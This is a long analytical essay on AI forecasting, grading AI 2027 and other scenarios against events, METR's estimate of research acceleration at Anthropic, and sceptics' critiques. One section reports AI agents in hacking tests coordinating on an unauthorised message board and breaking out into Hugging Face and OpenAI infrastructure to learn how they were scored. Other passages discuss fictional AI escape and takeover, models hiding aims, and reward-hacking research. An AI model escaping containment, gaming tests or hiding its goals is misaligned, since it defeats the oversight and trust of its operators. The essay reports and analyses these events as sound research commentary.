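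Kokotajlo's best-known success was imagining a world of people talking to chatbots. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), in which Kokotajlo evaluates his own essay, points out that he published it before ChatGPT existed. Scott Alexander, writing for Astral Codex Ten, says Kokotajlo "got it all right" but lists exceptions. The chip restrictions came sooner than Kokotajlo expected, and AI beat humans at the negotiation game Diplomacy in late 2022 rather than in 2025. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen. Three misses are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a forecaster can underestimate the pace of technology while overestimating its effects on society.

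An evaluation like this can't remove the selection problem. Kokotajlo wrote the first version at a workshop where other people also wrote future histories, and hardly anyone has gone back to grade theirs. *AI 2027* is less affected by this problem because many readers were already paying attention to him when it came out.

### AI 2027 in its first year

In February 2026, the team graded its own predictions for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) includes these:

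| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | the best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | OpenAI's reached about $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation in June | OpenAI had one in October |
| Rivals are 3–9 months behind the leader | they were about 0–2 months behind |
| Companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants, but few people use them | correct |
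| No unprompted outbursts as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 | doubtful, since xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" |

The *AI 2027* team judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on track. For the quantitative ones, it estimated the pace of events relative to the scenario, where 1 means equally fast and 0.5 means half as fast. A simple way to calculate this is to divide the predicted time by the actual time. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario had it reaching $500 billion in two months, but it took about six, a pace of about a third.

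The team sorted its predictions into categories and averaged the results, which gave a pace of 58% to 66%, or roughly 65%. Averaging the 15 predictions individually instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team prefers the lower figure because seven of the 15 concern computing power, where the scenario did well, and most of the team's uncertainty is about how capable an AI will be for a given amount of computing power. That is a sensible reason, but averaging the same predictions individually would have made the headline figure ten or twenty points higher.

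The figure for time horizons, the length of coding task that an AI can complete, depends even more on which forecast is used for comparison. METR's measurements for an 80% success rate were moving at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the team's April 2025 model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. But the graph the team originally published contained an error, and the pace was only 0.66 times that of the published curve. Progress was on track if judged by what the team meant to predict. A stricter assessment would use the published curve, because fixing a claim in advance requires holding the team to what it published.

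The lowest score was for uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up research. The team wrote *AI 2027* before METR published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them, so its estimate for early 2025 was too high, as the AI Futures Project later explained to a reader. The team's estimate for late 2025 was close to its old estimate for the beginning of the year, so uplift had made almost no progress along the scenario's timeline. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, one of the graders made a similar point about a score of 17% that a critic had quoted. He said the score was so low mostly because the team had revised its estimate of the level of uplift, not of how fast it was growing.

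### What the pace leaves out

The AI Futures Project used the 65% figure to adjust the scenario's dates. In the story, superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027, about 32 months after April 2025. At 65% of the pace, those 32 months become 49, which puts superintelligence in the middle of 2029. When the project also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the date moved to mid-2030.

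The calculation assumes that the same events will happen, only more slowly. But an average can hide an error in the input that matters most. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* illustrates this with an older forecast, Ajeya Cotra's estimate of when AI would transform the world. She came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing each dollar would buy, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, that is the difference between a fourfold improvement and one of more than 240-fold. This error threw off her estimated date even though the other two estimates were good.

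The 65% pace also reflects only what graders can measure. Another commenter pointed out that they can score benchmarks and revenue, but can't score a claim that a model is "aligned" until something goes badly wrong. The main claim about danger in *AI 2027*, that AIs acquire goals their developers never intended, therefore had almost no effect on the figure.

*AI 2027* overestimated progress on SWE-bench, as did respondents to a survey about 2025, who predicted that the best score at the end of the year would be 88% when it was 81%. The respondents also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. *AI 2027* was more accurate on revenue, although it forecast revenue for one company and the survey covered several. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher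 benchmark scores. Benchmark results are therefore a partial test of whether earlier or later dates are more accurate, though some people with late dates simply think benchmarks are a poor guide.

Independent gradings are rarer than gradings by a scenario's own author. One covers *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The grader also stated in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, a practice worth copying in other gradings.

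### Later, then earlier

When newspapers reported in January 2026 that the authors had pushed back their dates, they exaggerated the delay by comparing a mode with a median. But the dates really had moved later, and by November they had moved most of the way back. Kokotajlo's successive forecasts refer to different milestones, so only some of them are directly comparable:

| When he made the forecast | Milestone | His forecast |
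|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | median of 2028 |
| January 2026 | AGI | median of December 2030 |
| February 2026 | AI does all coding | median of 2029 |
| August 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 |

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best humans without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

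Forecasters should revise their forecasts when the evidence changes, but the team can't claim credit for both moving its dates later and then moving them earlier again. A fair assessment would use the dates published in April 2025. The most important of these, from the superhuman coder in March 2027 onwards, had not yet arrived when the team made its November forecast.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

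The biggest reason for the November change was METR's investigation of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR says it would not be surprised if the overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger thezvi quotes these conclusions at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and thinks this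 had obviously been happening.

The estimate also depends on how one analyses the data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR says the 1.4 figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that the points also fit quite well with a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. A one-off jump would be much weaker evidence of an accelerating trend.

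Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either problem would make the speed-up look larger than it is. But the estimate could prove too low if AI takes over more of the research.

AI's share of the speed-up is harder to establish. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treats those answers as very weak evidence.

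Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) why doubling the overall pace would take much more than doubling each researcher's output. Capabilities grow with both computing power and better algorithms, so if computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If computing power matters as much as their labour, labour has to increase by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easier discoveries get used up. Her estimate is close to what the employees reported, but she calls it very uncertain, and it assumes that METR is right about the doubling.

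Outsiders can check little of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Cotra adds that the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the continuing speed-up. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up could help others go faster. He may well be right, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's team had some disagreements about the evidence.

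### Five months ahead of the story

Lifland and colleagues convert METR's estimate into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. If the effects of the different causes multiply and AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, AI contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives about 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.4 at the top. If AI accounts for only half of the doubling, it contributes a factor of 1.4.

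They calculate that 1.7 is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although the scenario has AI speeding up software research 1.9 times by the end of 2026. The lower figure can be ahead because METR's 1.7 measures overall progress, to which computing power also contributes, while the scenario's 1.9 measures software alone. As Cotra's reasoning shows, an overall speed-up of 1.7 requires a larger one in software.

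The measure that did worst in February had moved ahead of the scenario by November. Some of that change is probably real, since Anthropic's scores started rising faster in October 2025, but some could come from a change of method. The February grade used the team's own guesses about uplift, while the November grade used the slope of a benchmark index and METR's guess about its cause.

The result was also unlikely according to the team's own model. In August, even the most aggressive version, which used Kokotajlo's settings, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. Lifland and colleagues conclude that the model was wrong and suggest several explanations without settling on one.

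A surprise this large could also be a reason to doubt the measurement. Suppose METR would report a figure this high 60% of the time if the true speed-up were at least 1.7, and 10% of the time if it were lower. Someone who fully trusted the model would start from 4% and end up at 20%:

(0.04 × 0.60) ÷ (0.04 × 0.60 + 0.96 × 0.10) = 0.20

Someone who had already doubted the model and started from 20% would end up at 60%. These numbers are invented to illustrate why two people could read the same report and still disagree about 2027.

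Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler extrapolations, most of which put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their old model gives a median of February 2027 if they keep only the runs that match the 1.7 figure. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of these methods rely on METR's report or on Anthropic's data about its own work.

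It is also too early to judge a sceptical rival forecast. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicted that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary would have happened and AI would still not be "meaningfully self-improving". METR's finding, if correct, counts against the second prediction. But Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was mainly assisting human researchers, and "meaningfully" is vague enough for both sides to claim they were right.

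Predictions may also become harder to grade just as the important dates arrive. The *AI 2027* timelines model implied that by the end of 2026, AIs would succeed 80% of the time at coding tasks that take a person about three weeks. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Nobody will be able to score the prediction properly without enough tasks of that length.

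### Agents that left the test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. According to METR, the agents were supposed to be isolated but had exchanged messages beforehand on a board that nobody had authorised. On 19 July, agents in another test got into OpenAI's own research infrastructure, which OpenAI has also described publicly.

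Earlier scenarios contain events like these. In *AI 2027*, the training that makes Agent-1 good at coding also makes it a good hacker. When its authors graded this prediction in February 2026, they thought AIs clearly helped human hackers a lot but weren't sure how much AIs could do alone. The July attack answered much of that question. In Joshua Clymer's story, copies of an AI escape from the company that made it, and Gwern Branwen's Clippy escapes by breaking into a website.

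The stories match what the agents did more closely than why they did it. In the stories, the AIs escape to gain power and then hide. METR thought the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, and people discovered the attack within days. An AI that breaks rules to do well on a test is still a serious problem, and a more capable one might do far more damage for the same reason. But an attack like this could happen both in a future where developers lose control and in one where the shock makes them more careful, so it is weak evidence for either. Branwen's fiction matches the attack about as well as a scenario forecast does, so it is hard to credit the forecasting method for the match.

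Evidence about speed doesn't settle how dangerous the models are either. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Nobody has been able to test the catastrophic ending of any of these scenarios. *AI 2027* places extinction in 2030, after a long chain of events that hadn't yet begun in late 2026. Correct predictions about revenue, chips and hacking make a scenario more credible on those subjects, but they are much weaker evidence about whether an AI would hide its goals for months and then kill people. Forecasts of extinction can also only be found wrong or not yet due, because nobody would survive to confirm a correct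 one.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Much older predictions are easier to check because their dates passed long ago. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, wanted to know whether people who think seriously about the distant future get it right. For *The track record of futurists seems fine*, he looked for people who had predicted something comparable to advances in AI, had probably been thoughtful about it, and whose fame didn't come from their predictions coming true. He chose the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and asked the consultancy Arb Research to score their predictions.

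Arb spent five person-weeks collecting predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Leech (2022) concluded in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Because they were chosen for their novels, this assessment largely avoids the selection problem that affects *What 2026 Looks Like*.

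Many of the grades are open to argument. Asimov's 1964 prediction that people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read passages from books is easy to grade as correct. But he also predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though a manned expedition would "be in the works". The first part was right, but grading the second depends on how serious a plan must be to count as "in the works". Heinlein's remarks about retiring to the Moon could be counted as one prediction, about retirement, or as two, with mass space travel as the other. Dan Luu, a programmer who has scored futurists' predictions himself, has criticised several evaluations of this kind.

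Whether a track record is "fine" also depends on the purpose. A writer who is right about half the time on questions that most people would get wrong has real foresight, but a government would still need to know which half to trust. Arb scored what the three writers said in nonfiction, where they were trying to describe the future, so its result is evidence about how well imaginative people can forecast. It does not show whether the events in their stories came true.

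## How do sceptics respond to scenarios and to stories?

A scenario can be right about chips and revenue and still fail to persuade people who doubt the catastrophe at the end. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, ran into these doubts in September 2026 when he resigned from Anthropic and said that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He then admitted that he needed to get better at explaining how, and wrote in a post quoted in Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end* that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

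Some sceptics complain that the warnings contain too little detail. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, so that people can prove or disprove them. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, which quotes her, compares the warnings with Elon Musk's promise to put people on Mars in five to seven years. People can check that promise by asking whether his company has a vehicle that could go there, which it doesn't. The claim that a superintelligence will somehow kill everyone gives them much less to check.

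Other sceptics call the details fiction. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told Gulf News that the arguments are "sci-fi" and appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking". In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls *AI 2027* "a work of fiction, not a work of science". The Spectator described parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's book as "third-rate sci-fi".

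Khlaaf and Marcus are each consistent, but it is hard to satisfy both because nobody can test the catastrophe itself before it happens. Experiments available today also cannot prove the opposite view, that a superintelligence would stay under control. Researchers can, however, test intermediate claims, such as the claim that models hide their aims during safety tests.

Engineers have a similar problem with rare accidents. Before a nuclear plant opens, its designers have to analyse how it could melt down. They can use well-understood physics and records of how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable records for superintelligence. Khlaaf's complaint is therefore a good reason to demand better evidence, but a weaker one for assuming the danger is small.

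### When refuting one plan refutes the risk

Arguments about these scenarios often focus on a particular weapon. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, told Scripps News that a much smarter AI could trick a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a PhD in microbiology, replied that making such a virus is like building with Lego without the instructions, because the sequence, the temperature and the order of the steps all have to be right. He added that designs for chemical weapons are already on the internet, but laws and supply controls have kept the weapons rare.

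Khlaaf pointed out that nuclear weapons systems have no connection to the public internet. She gave the example of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, which got in on a USB drive. Her example also supports Larsen's case a little, because it shows that an isolated system can be vulnerable if a person carries the attack inside.

A reader who sees several plans fail may conclude that there is no danger. Nate Soares thinks the details of the plans are irrelevant. He worries about an AI that could "start from almost nothing" and acquire its own weapons by methods humans wouldn't think of.

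People who share his view often compare this to chess. A beginner who plays a world champion can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat him, and he gains little by showing that one attack wouldn't work. But the champion has a record of winning, and both players start with the same pieces. A champion who starts without a queen or rooks may well lose to a decent amateur. Xing is in effect saying that an AI would start with very few pieces, because it has no hands, laboratory or suppliers of its own. The two sides disagree about how far intelligence can make up for this, and the chess comparison doesn't settle it.

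Refuting one scenario should change a reader's mind more if the refutation also rules out others. Suppose she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, of which 2 percentage points come from an engineered virus, and no two routes could happen together. If she learns that the virus is impossible, her estimate falls to 8 ÷ 98, or about 8.2%. But she may have rejected the virus for a more general reason, such as a belief that an AI would need human helpers to do anything dangerous, and that they would notice and stop it. This would rule out most of the other routes too, so her estimate might reasonably fall to 1%.

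She would also have good reason to lower her estimate a lot if the failed plan was the best one available. If the people who have studied the danger longest offer their most convincing plan and it doesn't work, the others are probably worse. Soares could reply that he picks examples because they are easy to explain. But someone who won't defend any plan can't expect others to put much trust in the claim that a superintelligence would find one. Xing calls that "handwaving", which he finds acceptable in a debate but not as a basis for legislation.

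The same reasoning applies to reassurance. Even if a critic refutes an optimist's claim that companies could simply switch off a dangerous AI, there may still be other ways to stop it.

### Eight lottery tickets

Marcus argues against the whole plot of *AI 2027*, not just its bioweapon. He says that it depends on a series of longshots, such as reliable AI agents and AIs that reason in neuralese. For the sake of argument, Marcus supposes that there are eight, gives each a 5% chance, which he considers generous, and treats them as independent:

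0.05⁸ ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻¹¹

That is about one in 26 billion, and he says he is vastly more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

The result depends almost entirely on the 5%, which he doesn't derive from anything. If each step had a 50% chance, the product would be about 0.4%, or a hundred million times higher. The steps also aren't independent, because an AI that was good at research would make several later breakthroughs more likely.

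The calculation also counts a delay as a failure. Marcus says that if one step comes late, the rest of the timeline moves back. The same catastrophe could then happen in 2035 instead of 2030. He also says that some steps, such as AIs escaping human control, may never happen, but that he can't promise AGI won't arrive within ten years. His better-supported claim is that people have more time to prepare than they do in the scenario.

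In 2025 he predicted that systems like Agent-1 would probably spend years as demos that still needed debugging. This now looks too pessimistic about the technology. If METR's estimates from Anthropic are roughly right, AI was substantially speeding up research there by autumn 2026.

His complaint about mechanisms is harder to answer. *AI 2027* describes five generations of agents without explaining how anyone builds the later ones. Agent-2, for example, learns from data that other AIs generate. This works well in mathematics, where software can check the answers, but nobody knows how to generate reliable data about what a 30% tariff would do to the world economy. A forecaster doesn't always need to know the mechanism, since people correctly expected computer chips to get faster for decades before anyone could design the later ones. That defence works for Agent-1, which continues a measured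 trend, but not for Agent-4, whose abilities exceed anything the trend has covered.

### Who gains from the warning?

Sceptics also object that AI companies benefit from the story. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry imposed it on everyone else. In Ball's account, journalists assume that the people who make a technology know best, and the companies encourage the belief that their products are dangerous because the people who make them are so brilliant. Guerrero-Saade thinks the story helps the companies recruit. Marcus calls scenarios like *AI 2027* practically marketing materials for OpenAI and Anthropic, which need investors to believe that AGI is near.

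If a company would issue the same warning whether or not its AI was dangerous, the warning alone is no evidence of danger. Readers then have to rely on evidence that outsiders can check, and on people who gain little from raising the alarm. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about its dangers. Yudkowsky and Soares want limits on computing that would end AI companies' plans. Executives can also profit from telling the public that AI is safe, so a financial interest doesn't always lead people to warn of danger.

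Ball also discusses Hinton, and says the real argument is about how the industry frames the subject, not about the numbers. A sincere researcher can absorb an industry's assumptions, for example that technical progress is inevitable. That suspicion is reasonable, but critics who object that the assumptions are wrong have to argue against them directly.

Some people doubt that those who warn of AI catastrophe believe what they say. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, assumes they are sincere and asks why they struggle to convince others that they are. He gives the example of Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who wrote a long and careful post about a roughly 20% chance that misaligned AI would make normal life impossible within a year, perhaps by killing the reader. Most people who believed that would be distraught, and Wennerberg finds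 it easier to believe the activists who chained themselves to OpenAI's gates.

But a calm tone doesn't show that someone is insincere. Surgeons and bomb-disposal officers talk calmly about death because they have to keep working. People who sounded frightened wouldn't necessarily be taken more seriously, since Wennerberg also says that the activists seem to have gone a little mad. He doesn't try to judge whether the predictions are true, and his essay is more useful as an account of why the public finds the people making them strange.

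Other critics worry that warnings of catastrophe distract from AI's present harms. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) review the unstated assumptions behind claims of existential risk and argue that such speculation gets in the way of regulating those harms. They would focus less on the worst possible consequences and more on how people and institutions actually use AI. Hoes and Gilardi found no such effect on the public's concerns, but a survey of the public can't show how legislators divide their limited time.

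### Does a scenario make one future look inevitable?

Saffron Huang, who works at Anthropic, calls the attempt at accuracy itself "highly counterproductive for good outcomes" in a post reproduced in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. She thinks *AI 2027* emphasises its authors' credentials but obscures the research with a very specific narrative, which gives readers the illusion that its near-term events are more or less inevitable. According to jasmi.news, she also thinks it hides how much influence people have.

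The usual reply is that the ending of *AI 2027* depends on a human choice, the committee's 6–4 vote, and that Kokotajlo presents the story as one possible future among many. Marcus also complained that *AI 2027* never considered working with China. *AI 2040*, from the same group, later made such cooperation central.

This answers only part of Huang's objection. In *AI 2027*, ten people make the decisive choice in a closed meeting, and voters, courts and most other countries have little influence on it. Even in *AI 2040*, humans eventually hand over some powers of government to AI. Wennerberg notes that the project also describes a "Plan S", in which nobody builds superintelligence, but gives it only a few short paragraphs and considers it unrealistic. When Scripps News asked Larsen whether he had any doubts that the current path leads to superintelligence, he said, "It's going to happen unless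 we take deliberate steps to stop it." His answer allows that people could choose to stop it, but not that the technology might stall.

Sceptics can respond by writing down a different future. Scott Alexander has said that one aim of *AI 2027* was to be concrete enough that readers would call it totally wrong and write their own version. *My AI Predictions for 2027* is one such version. Its author wrote it because he was looking forward to gloating at Christmas 2027 and realised that gloating wouldn't count unless he published his predictions first.

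*Slopworld 2035* imagines a world damaged by mediocre AI. Early on, an architecture firm announces that it will replace 99% of its architects with chatbots, which produce impressive 3D models of whatever building the customer describes. The author admits that the scenario is very unlikely but argues that it is in some ways more likely than the usual doomsday story. Comparing it with *AI 2027* at least shows that extrapolating from present trends can lead to more than one future.

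Kokotajlo would especially like to see detailed scenarios from optimists. He told jasmi.news that he was disappointed by a blog post in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described the next few years and ended happily. Kokotajlo thought Altman had written far too little about how anyone would make the AIs safe or who would control them. Marcus makes much the same complaint about *AI 2027*, that it skips the hard step.

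### Earlier apocalypses that never came

In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in April 2026, Ben Landau-Taylor places AI at the end of a long list of technologies that people expected to destroy civilisation. After the First World War, people feared bombers and poison gas, and the British politician Stanley Baldwin warned that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. The Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the seventeenth-century Thirty Years' War, and the bombed cities recovered. Later generations feared radioactive fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and nuclear winter.

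Landau-Taylor thinks fears about the end of civilisation follow a pattern. Careful thinkers show that something could destroy civilisation in principle. Some of them then vividly describe it happening within a decade or two, with caveats that journalists and activists drop as they repeat the story. People wait for twenty or thirty years and then lose interest. He counts *AI 2027* among these vivid descriptions. He argues that nobody can ever publicly prove its authors wrong, because they say they don't know the date.

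The record of failures counts much more heavily against some warnings than others. Suppose there have been six such predictions and each had an independent chance of coming true:

| Chance of each prediction coming true | Chance that all six fail |
|---|---|
| 1% | 94% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 90% | one in a million |

If AI belongs in the same group, the six failures are strong evidence against Soares's estimate, which has put the chance of catastrophe above 90%. They are much weaker evidence against the estimate of Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Six failures are less than twice as likely with a 1% chance of catastrophe each time as with a 10% chance.

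Any list of past extinction predictions will contain only failures, because nobody would survive to confirm a correct one. This matters less for most of Landau-Taylor's examples, since survivors could record the collapse of a civilisation. Some predictions also fail because people act on the warning. Landau-Taylor himself points out that governments made industry clean up its pollution in the 1970s and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. He is too quick to dismiss nuclear winter, since climate scientists still publish models in which a large nuclear war starves billions of people.

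Landau-Taylor agrees that readers should judge each prediction on its technical merits. His history is a good reason to suspect that an argument skips a step, particularly the step from "this is possible" to "this will happen soon", but it can't show that a given argument does so.

Critics also compare AI warnings to religion. In an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Ruby Thelot writes that stories where AI brings upheaval and then a new Eden share the structure of Judeo-Christian accounts of the end of the world. The resemblance may help explain why people find these stories gripping, but it doesn't make them false.

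In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz makes a broader case against putting numbers on AI risk. In 2023, nine forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200. A group that included 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, gave a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100. Véliz concludes that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless".

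Part of the gap comes from asking about different events and dates. The rest is good evidence that people are uncertain, but uncertainty doesn't mean the risk is low. Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, which is itself a judgement about how likely the catastrophe is.

### The slow world outside the laboratory

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that scenarios of sudden change leave out how slowly people and institutions adopt technology. Factories took decades to get much benefit from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread about as slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give society time to notice and correct problems.

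A defender of *AI 2027* can answer that its most important events happen inside one company, OpenBrain. Its AIs can improve their successors before hospitals or law firms adopt the technology. Slow adoption would delay the effects on most people's jobs, but not necessarily superintelligence.

Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that a superhuman coder would make AI research about five times as fast. Inference Magazine's review of their scenario puts the likely gain between 20% and threefold, because experiments limit research more than programming does. Results from small models often don't hold for large ones, so a company may have to test an idea at ten or twelve different sizes, and each test can take days or weeks. The scenario has 200,000 AI coders sharing about five million chips for experiments, or only 25 chips each, and the reviewer would rather have fewer coders and more chips.

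METR's later estimate partly supports each side. If AI was speeding up Anthropic's overall progress by about 1.7 times in late 2026, the speedup was still well below fivefold, but it came from AIs that weren't yet superhuman coders. The lower end of the reviewer's range now looks too low.

Slow adoption can also hold back research by reducing revenue, leaving a company with less money for chips and therefore fewer experiments. The review points out that *AI 2027* gives the leading company annualised revenue of $120 billion in the second quarter of 2027, while OpenAI expected to reach $125 billion in 2029. So far revenue has kept pace, with OpenAI's slightly ahead of the forecast at the end of 2025.

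In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", roughly AI that can replace people at practically every intellectual task. If strong AGI came soon, they agreed, it would not be a normal technology. All five thought that alignment was unsolved and that AIs shouldn't control critical systems. They wanted companies to be more open and governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve themselves out of public view. They still disagree mainly about whether strong AGI is close, so a policymaker could adopt much of their shared advice without deciding who is right.

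### Warnings that help themselves come true

A scenario might also change the future it describes. Palladium reports that Yudkowsky's predictions that superintelligence was near helped inspire Altman, Musk and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, to found the companies that are trying to build it. Marcus says that stories about a race between the United States and China make hawks in both countries more fearful, and that the hawks then give more money and power to the companies in the race.

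Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that this concern keeps him up at night a bit. He expects companies to show *AI 2027* to investors and to cite China as a reason for cutting corners on safety. But he thinks they would find another excuse if the scenario didn't exist, and that warning the public is still worthwhile. He compares staying silent to seeing a bus head for a cliff and saying nothing in case the driver accelerates.

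His two defences are slightly in tension, since he says that the scenario hardly affects the companies but hopes it will affect everyone else. It could still affect the public more, because many people at the companies already expected something like *AI 2027* and had less to learn from it. Nobody has measured either effect.

The worry that stories could teach AI models to misbehave is easier to test. Language models are trained on enormous amounts of text, including stories about AIs that deceive people, and might learn from those stories that AIs behave this way. Kokotajlo thinks a company that had to worry about this would already be in trouble. In his view, developers should remove *AI 2027* from the training data, but they shouldn't trust an AI whose good behaviour depends on its removal.

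In early 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested a version of the problem by giving partly trained models invented documents about reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Some documents described Claude as cheating often and others described it as never cheating, but none included an example of how to cheat. The models' behaviour shifted in the direction the documents described. Further training of the kind companies normally use removed the most serious cheating, but some subtler effects remained.

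In *Alignment Pretraining*, published in January 2026, Cameron Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch, varying what the training text said about AI. They asked the models to choose between aligned and misaligned actions in a range of situations. With ordinary training text, the models chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Extra documents about misbehaving AIs raised this to 51%, while those about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9%. Later training weakened the effects but didn't remove them.

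So descriptions of AI can influence how a model behaves, at least when small models answer questions about hypothetical situations. The experiment doesn't show that one published scenario has a noticeable effect, because the researchers added a large number of documents written for the purpose. Adding good examples changed the models far more than adding bad ones, which suggests a remedy that doesn't require people to stop publishing warnings. But Kokotajlo's point about the raccoons still applies, because the models' answers did depend on the stories they were trained on, and developers can't be sure they have found every such influence.

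### What moves sceptical experts?

In a small pilot study published in December 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked machine-learning researchers what they found convincing about AI safety. They recruited 28 researchers who had published at major conferences and asked them to rate eight essays and talks on how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. The researchers preferred technical material by people in their own field. Jacob Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI*, a series of posts about how larger models gain unexpected abilities, came first, and a talk by Joe Carlsmith about his argument for existential risk came last.

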